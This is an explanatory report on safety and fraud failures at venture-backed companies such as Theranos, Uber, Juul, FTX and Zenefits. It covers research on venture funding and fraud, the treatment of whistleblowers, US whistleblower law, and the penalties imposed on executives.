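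In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a digital token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article, about $8bn short of what it owed them. John Ray, who took over FTX and had previously managed Enron after its collapse, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". FTX did not have an accurate list of its own bank accounts, and managers approved payments by posting emojis in a chat. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

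Temasek said it had spent about eight months on due diligence before investing in FTX, and that such checks can reduce risks but not eliminate them. Due diligence can miss a well-hidden fraud, but any exchange should be able to show investors how its customers' deposits compare with the money it actually holds. FTX's outside investors put in nearly $2bn without getting any seats on its board. Most customers have since got back the dollar value of their accounts with interest, though they missed the later rise in the price of the coins they had owned.

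### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that uses AI to help companies show that they follow security and privacy rules. Its customers want documents such as a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how well a company protects data. Businesses often ask for this report before trusting a supplier with their customers' information. Y Combinator, a programme that invests in very young startups, backed Delve, and investors valued the company at $300m.

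Inc. reported that an anonymous writer accused Delve in spring 2026 of producing identical audit reports, inventing evidence of security controls and sending the audits to unaccredited firms overseas. Fortune (2026) also mentioned the allegations. Delve disputed them and said the reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates. Several customers announced they were moving to its competitors.

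According to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP of a TechCrunch article from 4 April 2026, Delve and Y Combinator had parted ways. Delve said it was removing auditors that fell below its standards and offering customers free new audits. Karun Kaushik, the chief executive, said that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which admits to poor quality but not to inventing evidence.

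If the allegations are true, the harm would spread further than it did at Zenefits, because it could reach organizations and people who never dealt with Delve. For example, a hospital or bank that relied on a false report could give people's private records to a supplier with weak security.

### Outdated rules and last safeguards

Zenefits had the best argument that the rule it evaded was outdated, because an exam tests what someone has learned better than a timer that measures how long a web page stays open. Requiring telephone brokers to file a form in every state is slow and teaches them nothing about insurance, although it lets each state discipline the people who sell there. Even the in-person examination for controlled drugs was a burden on patients who lived far from a psychiatrist, which is partly why the government keeps extending the waiver.

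But Kang's defence of Uber applies only when a company breaks a rule openly, and Zenefits never put its argument to the public. The macro worked only as long as regulators did not know about it, and it left employees certifying study hours that some had not done.

The cases also differ in what still protected customers after the company bypassed the rule. A Zenefits employee who skipped the study hours still had to pass an exam, and the policy still came from a licensed insurer. A Done patient with bipolar disorder was protected only by the clinician, who might spend 30 seconds on the refill, and a pharmacist, who could not see how little time the clinician had spent. Once a bot had approved a Robinhood customer, no employee normally considered whether that person should be trading options. FTX's customers had no protection if the company lent out their deposits.

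The time a check took was a poor guide to its importance. The 52 hours of study took each new Zenefits employee more than a week and probably protected customers the least. By contrast, opening a patient's record before signing an Adderall prescription takes a few minutes.

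## How far venture funding explains these failures

Uber, Theranos, WeWork, Juul and Cerebral all grew quickly on private investors' money, but so did thousands of startups that never had a scandal. Looking only at companies that became famous because something went wrong can make anything they have in common look like a cause, a problem known as selection bias. For example, founders and other executives controlled about half of the startup boards that Dyck and colleagues could observe, so any list of scandals would include plenty of founder-controlled companies even if control made no difference. The fact that Elizabeth Holmes and Adam Neumann could outvote their investors therefore does not by itself show that founder control caused the failures at Theranos and WeWork.

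Known fraud is also rare. Dyck and colleagues found fraud accusations against 1.85% of American venture-backed startups that were founded since 2000 and raised at least $10m. The share allegedly committing fraud each year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. A separate estimate for listed American companies is 0.96% a year, so startups do not look worse on these figures, although outsiders discover less of what happens inside private companies. The trend is more worrying, because fraud rates stayed level or fell over the same period at listed companies and at private companies owned by buyout funds. Tougher enforcement in general therefore probably does not explain the rise among startups.

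### Lawsuits after a stock-market listing

Dyck and colleagues collected 614 cases from the SEC, the Justice Department, court records and the news. They use "fraud" to mean alleged fraud. In 85 of the cases, a court had dismissed the lawsuit or the plaintiff had withdrawn it, and another 17 rested on news reports alone.

Nobody can count undetected frauds, but the researchers tried to limit the problem. They kept dismissed cases because judges often dismiss lawsuits for procedural reasons, such as a contract that requires arbitration. They predicted when an alleged fraud began, rather than when someone exposed it, and adjusted for company size, valuation and other factors that attract attention. To compare companies with and without venture funding, they used newly listed companies, which must all publish accounts and face lawyers looking for shareholders to represent.

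Among companies that listed between 2002 and 2023, 8.6% of the venture-backed ones and 3.4% of the others faced a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of a group of shareholders) over events that began within two years of the listing. Among the 1,707 companies with suitable accounts, the gap was 4.4 percentage points after adjusting for industry, year of listing, size and growth. That is 54% of the average rate for those companies.

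Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of fraud. Shareholders usually sue after a steep fall in the share price, and the comparison does not adjust for how far each company's shares fell. If young technology companies have more volatile share prices, they will face more lawsuits even if their managers are just as honest.

The researchers attribute the difference mainly to companies that listed from 2013 onward, after founders had gained power over their investors. But they estimated almost the same gap for 2002–2012 (4.5 points) as for 2013–2023 (4.3 points), which weakens the suggestion that founders' growing power caused it. The earlier estimate is less certain because it covers only 501 companies, compared with 1,206 in the later period.

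Dyck and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of venture capital from the kind of company that attracts it. They used the amount of venture capital available in each company's home state around the time of its founding, and estimated a much larger effect, about 19 points. The method assumes that the local supply of venture capital affects later lawsuits only by making a company more likely to get funding. This is a strong assumption because states such as California and Ohio differ in many other ways.

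### Founder control and crowded investor lists

To find out which startups were most at risk of fraud, the researchers followed 78,852 venture-backed companies year by year until an alleged fraud began or the company closed, was sold or went public. In an average year, an alleged fraud began at about seven in every 10,000 startups. The table shows how much higher or lower that chance was for startups that differed in one respect.

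| Difference between startups | Difference in the yearly chance of an alleged fraud beginning |
|---|---|
| Founders control the board | 88% higher |
| Investors own 10 percentage points more of the company | 22% lower |
| One more investor | 8.4% higher |
| 10 points more of the investors are not independent venture firms | 8.4% higher |
| 10 points more of the money carried a liquidation preference larger than the sum invested | 15% higher |
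| One founder instead of several | 18% higher |

The 88% increase amounts to only about six extra cases a year for every 10,000 startups. The estimate is also uncertain. Only about a quarter of the yearly records showed who sat on the board. Excluding class actions reduced the effect of founder control to about 47%, and that result could more easily have been due to chance.

Founder control still predicted fraud when Dyck and colleagues compared the same startup in different years. Permanent traits of a company, such as the honesty of a founder who stays throughout, therefore can't explain the link. This does not prove that control causes fraud, because a founder who plans to deceive investors has good reason to secure control first. Dyck and colleagues describe these results as correlations.

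Investors have an interest in stopping a founder from lying to them, which could explain why startups with investor-controlled boards had the least alleged fraud. They have less reason to stop a founder who harms customers or evades a regulator while the company's value keeps rising, so the finding does not rule out that investors push founders into those kinds of misconduct. Juul's early investors had enough power on the board to slow its sales but did not use it. The result for liquidation preferences supports the risk-seeking account.

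Having many investors probably weakens oversight, because each one has a small stake and can leave the checking to somebody else. Mutual funds, hedge funds and wealthy individuals may also have less time or expertise for checking than a venture firm. The families who each put $100m or more into Theranos fit this description.

Booms also seem to make fraud more likely. When startup valuations in an industry were one standard deviation higher, companies raising their first venture round were 27% more likely to be accused of fraud later, an increase from about 0.9% to 1.2%. A second method, which used the flow of money into buyout funds to isolate the effect of plentiful capital, put the increase at 139%. Because the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

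The researchers matched each accused founder with a similar founder who had never been accused, and followed both for six years. The accused founders launched just as many new venture-backed startups as the others. The accused group includes founders whose cases had been dismissed, and the comparison does not show whether they had to accept worse terms from investors.

Most safety failures fall outside the data. Dyck and colleagues excluded bribery, labour violations, competition cases and personal misconduct. Investors were victims in 89% of the SEC cases, and the general public in only 6.5%. Theranos and FTX are in the sample, but a fatal crash like Uber's would count only if somebody sued over what the company had told investors. Lyft appears because shareholders alleged that it had misrepresented how often assaults happened on its rides, a case it settled for $25m.

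### Injuries and survival in Oregon

The best large study of whether safety benefits a business concerns ordinary employers. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014. It measured safety by claims for injuries that kept a worker off work for at least three days or were likely to cause permanent disability, because serious injuries are harder to hide.

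Organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the researchers had expected safe employers to last longer because they would attract and keep better workers. The researchers adjusted for industry, growth and output per worker, sometimes using rough substitutes for these measures, but could not show why injuries and survival were linked. Safety may cost more than it saves, or busy workplaces may both last longer and injure more people in ways the adjustments missed.

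The benefit was largest for older organisations with more than 100 employees, and those with fewer than 30 gained little or nothing. At young, small or fast-growing companies, high injury costs were more likely to threaten survival. A hypergrowth startup is young and growing fast but has investors' cash to pay for mistakes, so it is hard to know which group it resembles. The study covers injuries to workers, who can claim compensation from their employer. An injured pedestrian or patient may find it harder to get compensation from the company.

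In the Oregon data, Pagell and colleagues found no general tendency for the market to weed out unsafe employers. Hardly any of those employers can have had venture funding, because so few companies get it. The incentive to economise on safety is much older and more widespread than the venture industry.

Shareholders in listed companies can strengthen that incentive. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries and illness than those that missed or comfortably beat them. The first group had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in spending that managers could postpone. They had reason to worry about falling short, since eBay's share price dropped 22% when it missed one forecast by a penny (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not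 Mix*, 2017).

Attention from the stock market can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. The two findings are compatible because a forecast gives managers a target, while analysts who ask about accidents make it harder to meet that target by putting workers at risk.

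### Six companies from the inside

Statistics on lawsuits and injuries show little about how a company's priorities change after it takes venture money. *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital* (Aguirre, 2025) draws on more than five years of research on six firms, including over 150 interviews and hundreds of internal and archival documents. The firms had social aims, such as better nutrition, as well as financial ones.

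Aguirre found that venture funding crowded out the social aims even when nobody opposed them. Founders still believed in the mission, and some investors supported it, but managers turned their attention to growing quickly and finding a buyer or going public. Part of the reason is that even a successful startup has to hurry. A fund that doubles its investors' money in six years earns them about 12% a year, while one that takes ten years earns about 7%, no better than an ordinary stock-market fund.

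The same thing happened with impact investors, who look for social benefits as well as profit. They tended to assume that the benefits would grow automatically with sales, and otherwise relied on the usual quick and lucrative exit. But a related study by Theodore Khoury and colleagues found that venture-backed companies did significantly better on matters such as fair wages and carbon emissions when their investors had committed to responsible investment, although venture-backed companies in general had poorer records and improved more slowly. Portland State University's *New PSU study spotlights the dark side of venture capitalist funding* reports that the venture-backed companies also had lower sales and profit margins, so some may simply have had less to spend.

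Fieldwork like Aguirre's is good at showing how a change happens, and here it suggests that people can skip a safety check without being told to, because they are all thinking about the next funding round. But Aguirre did not set out to show how common this is, and six firms are too few to show it. Neglecting a social mission is also different from skipping a check that protects people. Aguirre's opening example, the baby-food company Plum Organics, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of venture funding. Plum gave up its certification as a socially responsible business several years after Campbell Soup bought it, so Campbell may have influenced the decision more than Plum's early investors did.

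### Character, regulators, technology and competition

Part of the explanation must be that some founders are less honest than others, as the contrast between Uber and Lyft in Portland suggests. But in its summary for ECGI, a European network of corporate governance researchers, *Venture Fraud* argues that the incentives and constraints around founders matter more than who the founders are. The paper's measures of control and ownership had 5.6 times the explanatory power of founders' education, age, sex and experience.

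That comparison is limited evidence, because the list of founders' traits includes no measure of honesty and both groups of variables explained only a tiny fraction of the variation between startups. The stronger argument against blaming character is that the same startup was more likely to begin an alleged fraud when its founders controlled the board. Character and funding are also hard to separate, because venture firms look for founders who are willing to take extreme risks.

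Weak regulation explains much of why nobody stopped these companies sooner. Uber had the same investors when it moved its test cars from California to Arizona, and Arizona let the testing continue. But regulators were sometimes weak because companies had worked to weaken them, and Uber could hardly have afforded its lobbying without investors' money.

New technology is a less convincing excuse for these failures. Nobody had much experience of testing self-driving cars in 2018, but the basic safety management that Uber's division lacked was already well established, as was the bookkeeping that FTX neglected. Novelty did make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company was lying or its experiment had just not worked yet, and Holmes benefited from that for years.

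Competition can reduce safety even without venture capital. McManus and Schaur, in *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, found that growing imports from China between 1996 and 2007 raised injury rates at American manufacturers that made competing goods, particularly at smaller sites. They argue that a company close to shutting down moves money from safety into production. Walgreens, an established listed company, went ahead with Theranos partly because it feared losing the deal to CVS.

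### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had neither venture investors nor a founder in charge when it developed the 737 MAX. In 2011 its rival Airbus was winning large orders for a more fuel-efficient plane, and Boeing responded by fitting bigger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator, and promised Southwest Airlines $1m off each plane if regulators required that training.

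The software helped cause two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about how the software worked. The agency had delegated much of the plane's approval to Boeing employees.

Boeing's case has much in common with the startups: a race with a rival, a check that would have cost time and money, a regulator that relied on the company, and employees who misled that regulator. Volkswagen's emissions software is another example from an old and closely watched company. The two cases show that this kind of failure can happen without venture money, but they do not rule out that venture money makes it more likely. Both cases are well known because something went wrong, so comparing them with Uber and Theranos cannot show which kind of company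 fails more often.

### From funding to harm

Solid evidence shows that venture funds depend on a few very large successes and have limited time to achieve them. It is also reasonably clear that alleged fraud is more common at startups that have more investors and give them less control, but it is not clear that one causes the other.

There is much less evidence that investors actively push companies to take dangerous risks. That claim rests on a plausible theory, one lawsuit that ended in a settlement, Neumann's story about a car ride with Masayoshi Son, and a former Juul manager's memory of what directors said. Aguirre's fieldwork makes a weaker claim more believable, that investors' deadlines shape what managers pay attention to. The weaker claim also fits Cerebral and Zenefits better. Cerebral's chief executive set the prescribing target, and Zenefits's chief executive wrote the macro.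 Prosecutors did not blame an investor for this in their agreement with Cerebral, nor did the SEC in its order against Zenefits.

The evidence is weakest on whether venture-backed companies injure their customers or the public more often than similar companies without venture money. Cerebral's emails and Uber's decision to put one person in each test car show individual companies putting growth ahead of safety, but none of the large studies makes that comparison. Researchers could start by matching injury claims like Oregon's, or product recalls, to lists of venture-backed companies.

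## What happened to employees who reported problems

Employees at Theranos and Uber warned their managers about serious problems long before the public heard of them. A former finance executive at Juul says he did the same, although he later lost his case against the company. Some of these employees faced retaliation, meaning punishment such as dismissal, threats or lawsuits for reporting wrongdoing.

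### Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung at Theranos

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung joined Theranos soon after university. Shultz worked on the team that checked the accuracy of the Edison's tests, and Cheung worked in the laboratory. Both saw colleagues throw out inconvenient results. According to BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*, Cheung testified that staff would delete up to two of the six data points in a quality check to make it pass.

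Shultz complained to Elizabeth Holmes, who referred him to a vice-president. KQED reports that the vice-president told him later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results. Shultz also complained to New York State under an alias. Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* reports that Shultz then emailed his concerns to Holmes and got a contemptuous reply from Balwani, the company's president. Shultz resigned after eight months at the company.

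Cheung did not approach Holmes because she knew Tyler Shultz was already doing so. They also went to George Shultz, Tyler's grandfather and a Theranos director. He dismissed their concerns, according to Cheung's testimony in Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*.

At the trial, Holmes's lawyer pointed out that many of Cheung's superiors had advanced degrees (Courthouse News). A new graduate can misread a technical procedure, but Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, had similar worries and also spoke to Carreyrou. In an interview quoted by Dark Daily (2022), Carreyrou said he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, and that having Shultz and Cheung to corroborate it was "absolutely critical".

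The worst retaliation came in 2015, after both had left and Carreyrou had begun his reporting. Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement, and its lawyers pressed him to name other sources. Carreyrou writes that two of the lawyers were waiting upstairs when Shultz went to his grandfather's house for what he thought was a private talk. Theranos also hired private investigators to follow him. In Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, Shultz recalled his parents urging him to give in: "Just sign it, and move on with your life." He refused, and the family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

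Cheung received a threatening letter from Theranos's lawyers, delivered by a man who seemed to have been following her. Around the same time, she contacted CMS, the laboratory regulator. Its inspection that autumn led Theranos to void two years of Edison results.

### Susan Fowler and Robbie Miller at Uber

Susan Fowler complained about harassment, but her case shows how Uber's managers treated employees who reported something unwelcome. On her first day with her team in late 2015, her manager sent her messages suggesting sex. She took screenshots and reported him. In *Reflecting on one very, very strange year at Uber*, Fowler recalls that human resources and senior managers told her it was his first offence, and that the managers called him "a high performer". She could move to another team, or stay and probably get a bad review from him. One official told her that a bad review would not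 count as retaliation because she had been given a choice.

Fowler moved to another team and later met other women who said they had reported the same manager before she joined Uber. Her attempts to transfer again failed, the second time because managers had lowered her performance score after her official review. The lower score also lost her a place on a Stanford course that Uber paid for. Another manager then told her that Uber could fire her if she reported his boss again. She writes that the personnel department and the chief technology officer both admitted the threat was illegal but did nothing.

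She left in December 2016 and published her account in February 2017. VICE News reported that Uber ordered an urgent investigation. In June, Uber dismissed more than 20 people after a law firm reviewed 215 complaints. In 2019, Uber agreed to pay $4.4m to settle a case with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The agency had found reasonable cause to believe Uber had allowed a culture of harassment and retaliation. This was an official finding but not a court judgment, and Uber did not admit wrongdoing.

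On 13 March 2018, shortly before a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving division, sent an 890-word email to the division's head, its vice-president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that he called the software dangerous and said Uber had neither trained its operators properly nor dismissed those who repeatedly made mistakes. He also wrote that a test car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

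Miller also proposed putting a second employee back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Elaine Herzberg died that Sunday. Uber did not put a second person back in its cars until it resumed testing in December, the same month The Information published the email.

The executives had only three full working days between the email and the weekend of the crash, so their failure to act on it in time is weak evidence of how Uber handled warnings in general. The fact that Miller had to explain the problem at all is stronger evidence, because Uber had cut the crews the previous autumn and had already caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in its own reviews. Miller also used the email to ask for "a culture rooted in safety", Fortune (2018) reported, and 20 months later the NTSB blamed the lack of one.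 Miller left Uber the month he sent the email, and there is no public evidence that Uber punished him.

### Siddharth Breja's case against Juul

Siddharth Breja was Juul's senior vice-president of global finance. His *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2019) alleges that he learned in March 2019 that Juul had shipped about 250,000 refill kits, or a million pods, made with contaminated mint liquid. Juul had asked him to recover about $7m from the supplier. He says he told the chief financial officer that the company should recall the pods or at least warn customers, and thought it hypocritical to charge the supplier for a fault that Juul would not disclose.

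The complaint alleges that the chief financial officer told Breja to remember his loyalty to the company and pointed out that his shares had not yet vested. Juul dismissed Breja on 21 March, nine days after he says he raised the issue. A quarter of his shares would have vested at the end of May. He valued the shares he lost at more than $10m.

Juul called the claims baseless. In Winsor's *Former Juul executive sues company over contaminated e-cigarette pods* (2019), a spokesperson said Breja lacked the leadership qualities his job required, and that Juul had investigated the manufacturing issue and found the product met all applicable specifications. Nobody has linked the pods to a specific illness.

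Juul asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. The arbitrator ruled against Breja and ordered him to pay some of Juul's legal costs, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Former Juul Exec Loses Contamination Case*. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in August 2023, and Breja cannot refile it. His allegations remain unproven. The lawyers gave no details of the arbitrator's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the arbitrator found that the pods were safe, that Juul had fired Breja for other reasons, or both.

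### How companies keep employees quiet

Startups commonly ask new employees to sign confidentiality agreements, and they have good reasons to protect designs and customer lists. But some companies also use these agreements to treat evidence of wrongdoing as a trade secret. Courts often refuse to enforce an agreement that hides a crime, but an employee may have to pay a lawyer to find that out. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own costs, so the Shultz family could have won in court and still lost $400,000 to legal fees, a sum Theranos could treat as an ordinary expense.

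Dismissal is a stronger threat at a startup because employees may lose shares as well as wages. Dorney (2023) explains in *Taking Stock of Startup Stock Options* that large private companies give staff much of their pay in shares they can't readily sell. Employees also have no published accounts to help them judge what the shares are worth, and the usual way of valuing private companies overstates their value.

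Suppose an engineer has options to buy 20,000 shares at $2 each, and the latest funding round priced the shares at $22. On paper she has gained $400,000. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, many option plans give her about 90 days to buy the shares or lose them. Buying them costs $40,000, and she may also owe tax on the $400,000 before she can sell any shares. She can postpone both costs by staying. If she stays and reports a serious problem that becomes public, her equity and that of her colleagues may lose most of its value.

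Owning shares can therefore keep employees quiet even if nobody threatens them. OpenAI later made this pressure explicit in exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

### Gaps in American whistleblower law

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It bars listed companies from punishing employees who tell a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress about fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. Employees have 180 days to complain of retaliation and can get back their jobs and lost pay. Employers can't force these claims into arbitration, according to the text of the law in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

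Most startups fall outside the law because their shares are not publicly traded. However, in 2014 the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. Theranos employees might have tried this argument, since Theranos did work for Walgreens, a listed company. But a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a similar claim in 2014 from someone who accused a private employer of overcharging the drug company Merck, because the alleged fraud was not against Merck's shareholders.

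The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too, because they also break the law if they lie to investors. It offers rewards for information that leads to large penalties and double back pay to employees who suffer retaliation. However, it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

The Supreme Court applied that definition strictly in 2018. Paul Somers had told senior managers at Digital Realty, a listed property company, that his supervisor had removed internal financial controls. He said the company fired him for reporting this. He sued under Dodd-Frank seven months later, because the deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley had passed. All nine justices ruled against him because he had never reported the problem to the SEC. Somers and the government had argued that this reading would not protect employees who first tried to fix a problem internally. According to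 SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind*, the court thought the result fitted Congress's aim of getting people to contact the SEC.

The table shows what the two laws cover when an employee reports a fraud on investors.

| The employee tells | At a listed company | At a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Only a manager | Sarbanes-Oxley | Neither law |
| Another federal agency | Sarbanes-Oxley | Neither law |
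| The SEC | Both laws | Dodd-Frank |
| Only a journalist | Neither law | Neither law |

The bottom row reflects a 2011 Ninth Circuit ruling in favour of Boeing, which had fired two auditors for talking to a newspaper. Shultz complained to Holmes and New York State, and Cheung wrote to CMS, so neither law would have protected their reports.

Both laws also deal with fraud and financial rules, so Miller's warning that the cars were dangerous would not have qualified even if Uber had been listed, unless he could show that Uber was deceiving its shareholders. State law fills part of this gap. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law to the government or to a manager who can deal with it. Breja sued partly under that law, but his case still went to arbitration. Since 2022, federal law has let employees with sexual harassment claims refuse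 arbitration, which would help someone in Fowler's position but not someone who objects to an unsafe product.

SEC Rule 21F-17 also prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Monolith settled without admitting or denying the findings.

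According to NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, this was the first such case against a private company that was not a broker or investment adviser. Twenty-two former employees had signed the agreements, so the fine came to about $10,000 per employee. The rule protects only contact with the SEC, so a startup that threatens an employee for talking to a newspaper or a laboratory inspector does not necessarily break it.

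In May 2016, about a year after Theranos began threatening Shultz, Congress protected employees from liability for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. Winship, a law professor, has proposed extending whistleblower protection to employees of private companies, because investors and the SEC get so little other information about those companies.

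Whistleblower rewards may also have become less dependable. *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reports that the SEC made no awards in the last three months of 2025, after rejecting a record number of claims. A government shutdown took up nearly half of that period, so those months are a poor guide to the long run. But SEC chair Paul Atkins has said the programme creates "perverse incentives".

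### Which route worked

None of these employees' internal reports solved the problem in time. These cases don't show that internal reporting usually fails, because books are rarely written about faults that managers fix after a report. Zenefits's lawyers learned of the macro from a manager, but only after an upcoming news report had prompted the company to review its conduct.

Fowler's essay brought the fastest response. Uber began an investigation within a day, after her complaints had achieved almost nothing in a year. MPR News' *Uber whistleblower takes on Silicon Valley, armed with Stoic philosophy* (2020) credits her with bringing down Travis Kalanick, though a trade-secrets lawsuit, Greyball and nervous investors also contributed. Fowler had already found another job, had kept records, and described behaviour any reader could understand. An essay by a junior laboratory worker about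 deleted data points would have been harder for the public to judge and easier for Theranos to deny.

At Theranos, the press and a regulator together probably achieved more than either would have alone. Carreyrou could compare several insiders' accounts and had a newspaper's lawyers behind him, but he could not enter the laboratory, demand records or impose sanctions, as CMS could. Shultz's earlier complaint to New York State had brought no public action, so contacting a regulator was not enough by itself. Cheung complained to CMS, which had the power to inspect the California laboratory, shortly before the Wall Street Journal put Theranos on its front page.

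## Who was held responsible

Two Theranos executives went to prison after employees, a journalist and laboratory inspectors exposed the company. Juries also convicted executives at FTX and Done, as well as Uber's former security chief. No executive at Juul, WeWork, Cruise, Cerebral or Robinhood is publicly known to have faced criminal charges. The last column of the table shows each company's main payments divided by a valuation from near its peak.

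| Case | Individuals | Company's main payments | Share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: Greyball | No known charges | None known | None |
| Uber: fatal crash | Operator pleaded guilty: 3 years' probation | Undisclosed settlement with family | Unknown |
| Uber: data breach | Security chief convicted: 3 years' probation | $148m settlement | 0.2% of $68bn |
| Cruise | No known charges | $2.1m | Under 0.01% of $30bn |
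| Theranos | Holmes and Balwani convicted: 10¼ and almost 13 years | $4.65m in Arizona refunds | 0.05% of $9bn |
| WeWork | No known charges | None known | None |
| Juul | No known charges | About $2.6bn in settlements | 7% of $38bn |
| Zenefits | Conrad settled with the SEC for about $534,000 | $11m in state penalties | 0.2% of $4.5bn |
| Cerebral | No known charges | $3.65m forfeited | 0.08% of $4.8bn |
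| Done | Ruthia He and Brody convicted: 6 and 2 years | Indicted in December 2025 | Unknown |
| Robinhood | No known charges | $69.6m | 0.2% of $32bn |
| FTX | Bankman-Fried convicted: 25 years | Bankrupt | Not comparable |

### Holmes, Balwani and the patients

In January 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of fraud against them, involving transfers of more than $140m. The jury acquitted her of conspiring to defraud patients and of three other counts of fraud, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Theranos Founder Elizabeth Holmes Found Guilty Of Investor Fraud*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Elizabeth Holmes, et al* lists those three counts as also involving patients. The jury could not agree on three more counts of defrauding investors.

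Even in the charges involving patients, prosecutors accused Holmes of fraud for lying to sell blood tests, not of endangering patients. One juror later said in an interview that the jury saw her as a step removed from the patients, whereas she had dealt with investors herself.

In a separate trial, a different jury convicted Balwani, who had overseen the laboratory, on all 12 counts, including those for deceiving patients, as Diaz (2022) reported in *Ramesh ‘Sunny’ Balwani is sentenced to nearly 13 years*. The judge ordered Holmes and Balwani to repay $452m to 12 investors, but none of that money is for patients.

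On 26 March 2026 Judge Edward Davila cut Holmes's sentence from 135 months to 123 under a new rule for first-time offenders. The rule applies only if the offender did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". Prosecutors argued that taking more than $450m from 12 investors was substantial by any measure. They cited another appeals court's refusal to grant a reduction to a man who took $1.2m from 30 people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reproduces much of the decision.

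Davila replied that losing $1m might ruin one person and hardly affect another, so he needed evidence that a particular victim had suffered hardship. The investors had signed statements that they could afford to lose everything they put in. One told the government he had lost nearly 15% of his wealth, but Davila did not think this established hardship. Under his reading, defrauding small savers can lead to a longer sentence than a much larger fraud against billionaires.

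Prosecutors also pointed out that Holmes had repaid very little, still did not accept responsibility, and was advising her partner on raising money for a diagnostics startup. Davila thought she was too notorious to repeat the fraud in the same way.

Holmes also asked President Trump's administration in 2025 to commute her sentence, and the request was still pending when it became public, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). By September her scheduled release date was 22 February 2030, as Barmann (2026) reported in *OMG Elizabeth Holmes Is Reportedly Getting Moved to a Halfway House*. She has approval to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026). By then she will have spent about four years and three months in prison.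 The Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

### Uber's test operator and its security chief

The only person convicted over Elaine Herzberg's death was the operator in the driver's seat. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Arizona county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months later.

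Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the television show and had looked down at work messages on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case against the operator was simpler than any case against Uber would have been, because a camera had recorded where she was looking. At Uber, several managers shared the decisions to put one person in each car, leave most recordings unwatched and switch off Volvo's braking system. Even with those decisions in place, an attentive operator could still have stopped the car. But the managers had far more power than she did to make the testing safe.

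The longest prison sentence connected with Uber's self-driving programme was for stealing a trade secret, not for a safety failure. In 2020 a judge gave Anthony Levandowski, a former head of the division, 18 months for stealing it from Google, his previous employer. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, was convicted of covering up a data breach. In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers, including about 600,000 driving-licence numbers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days before the hackers made contact. He did not tell the agency about the new breach.

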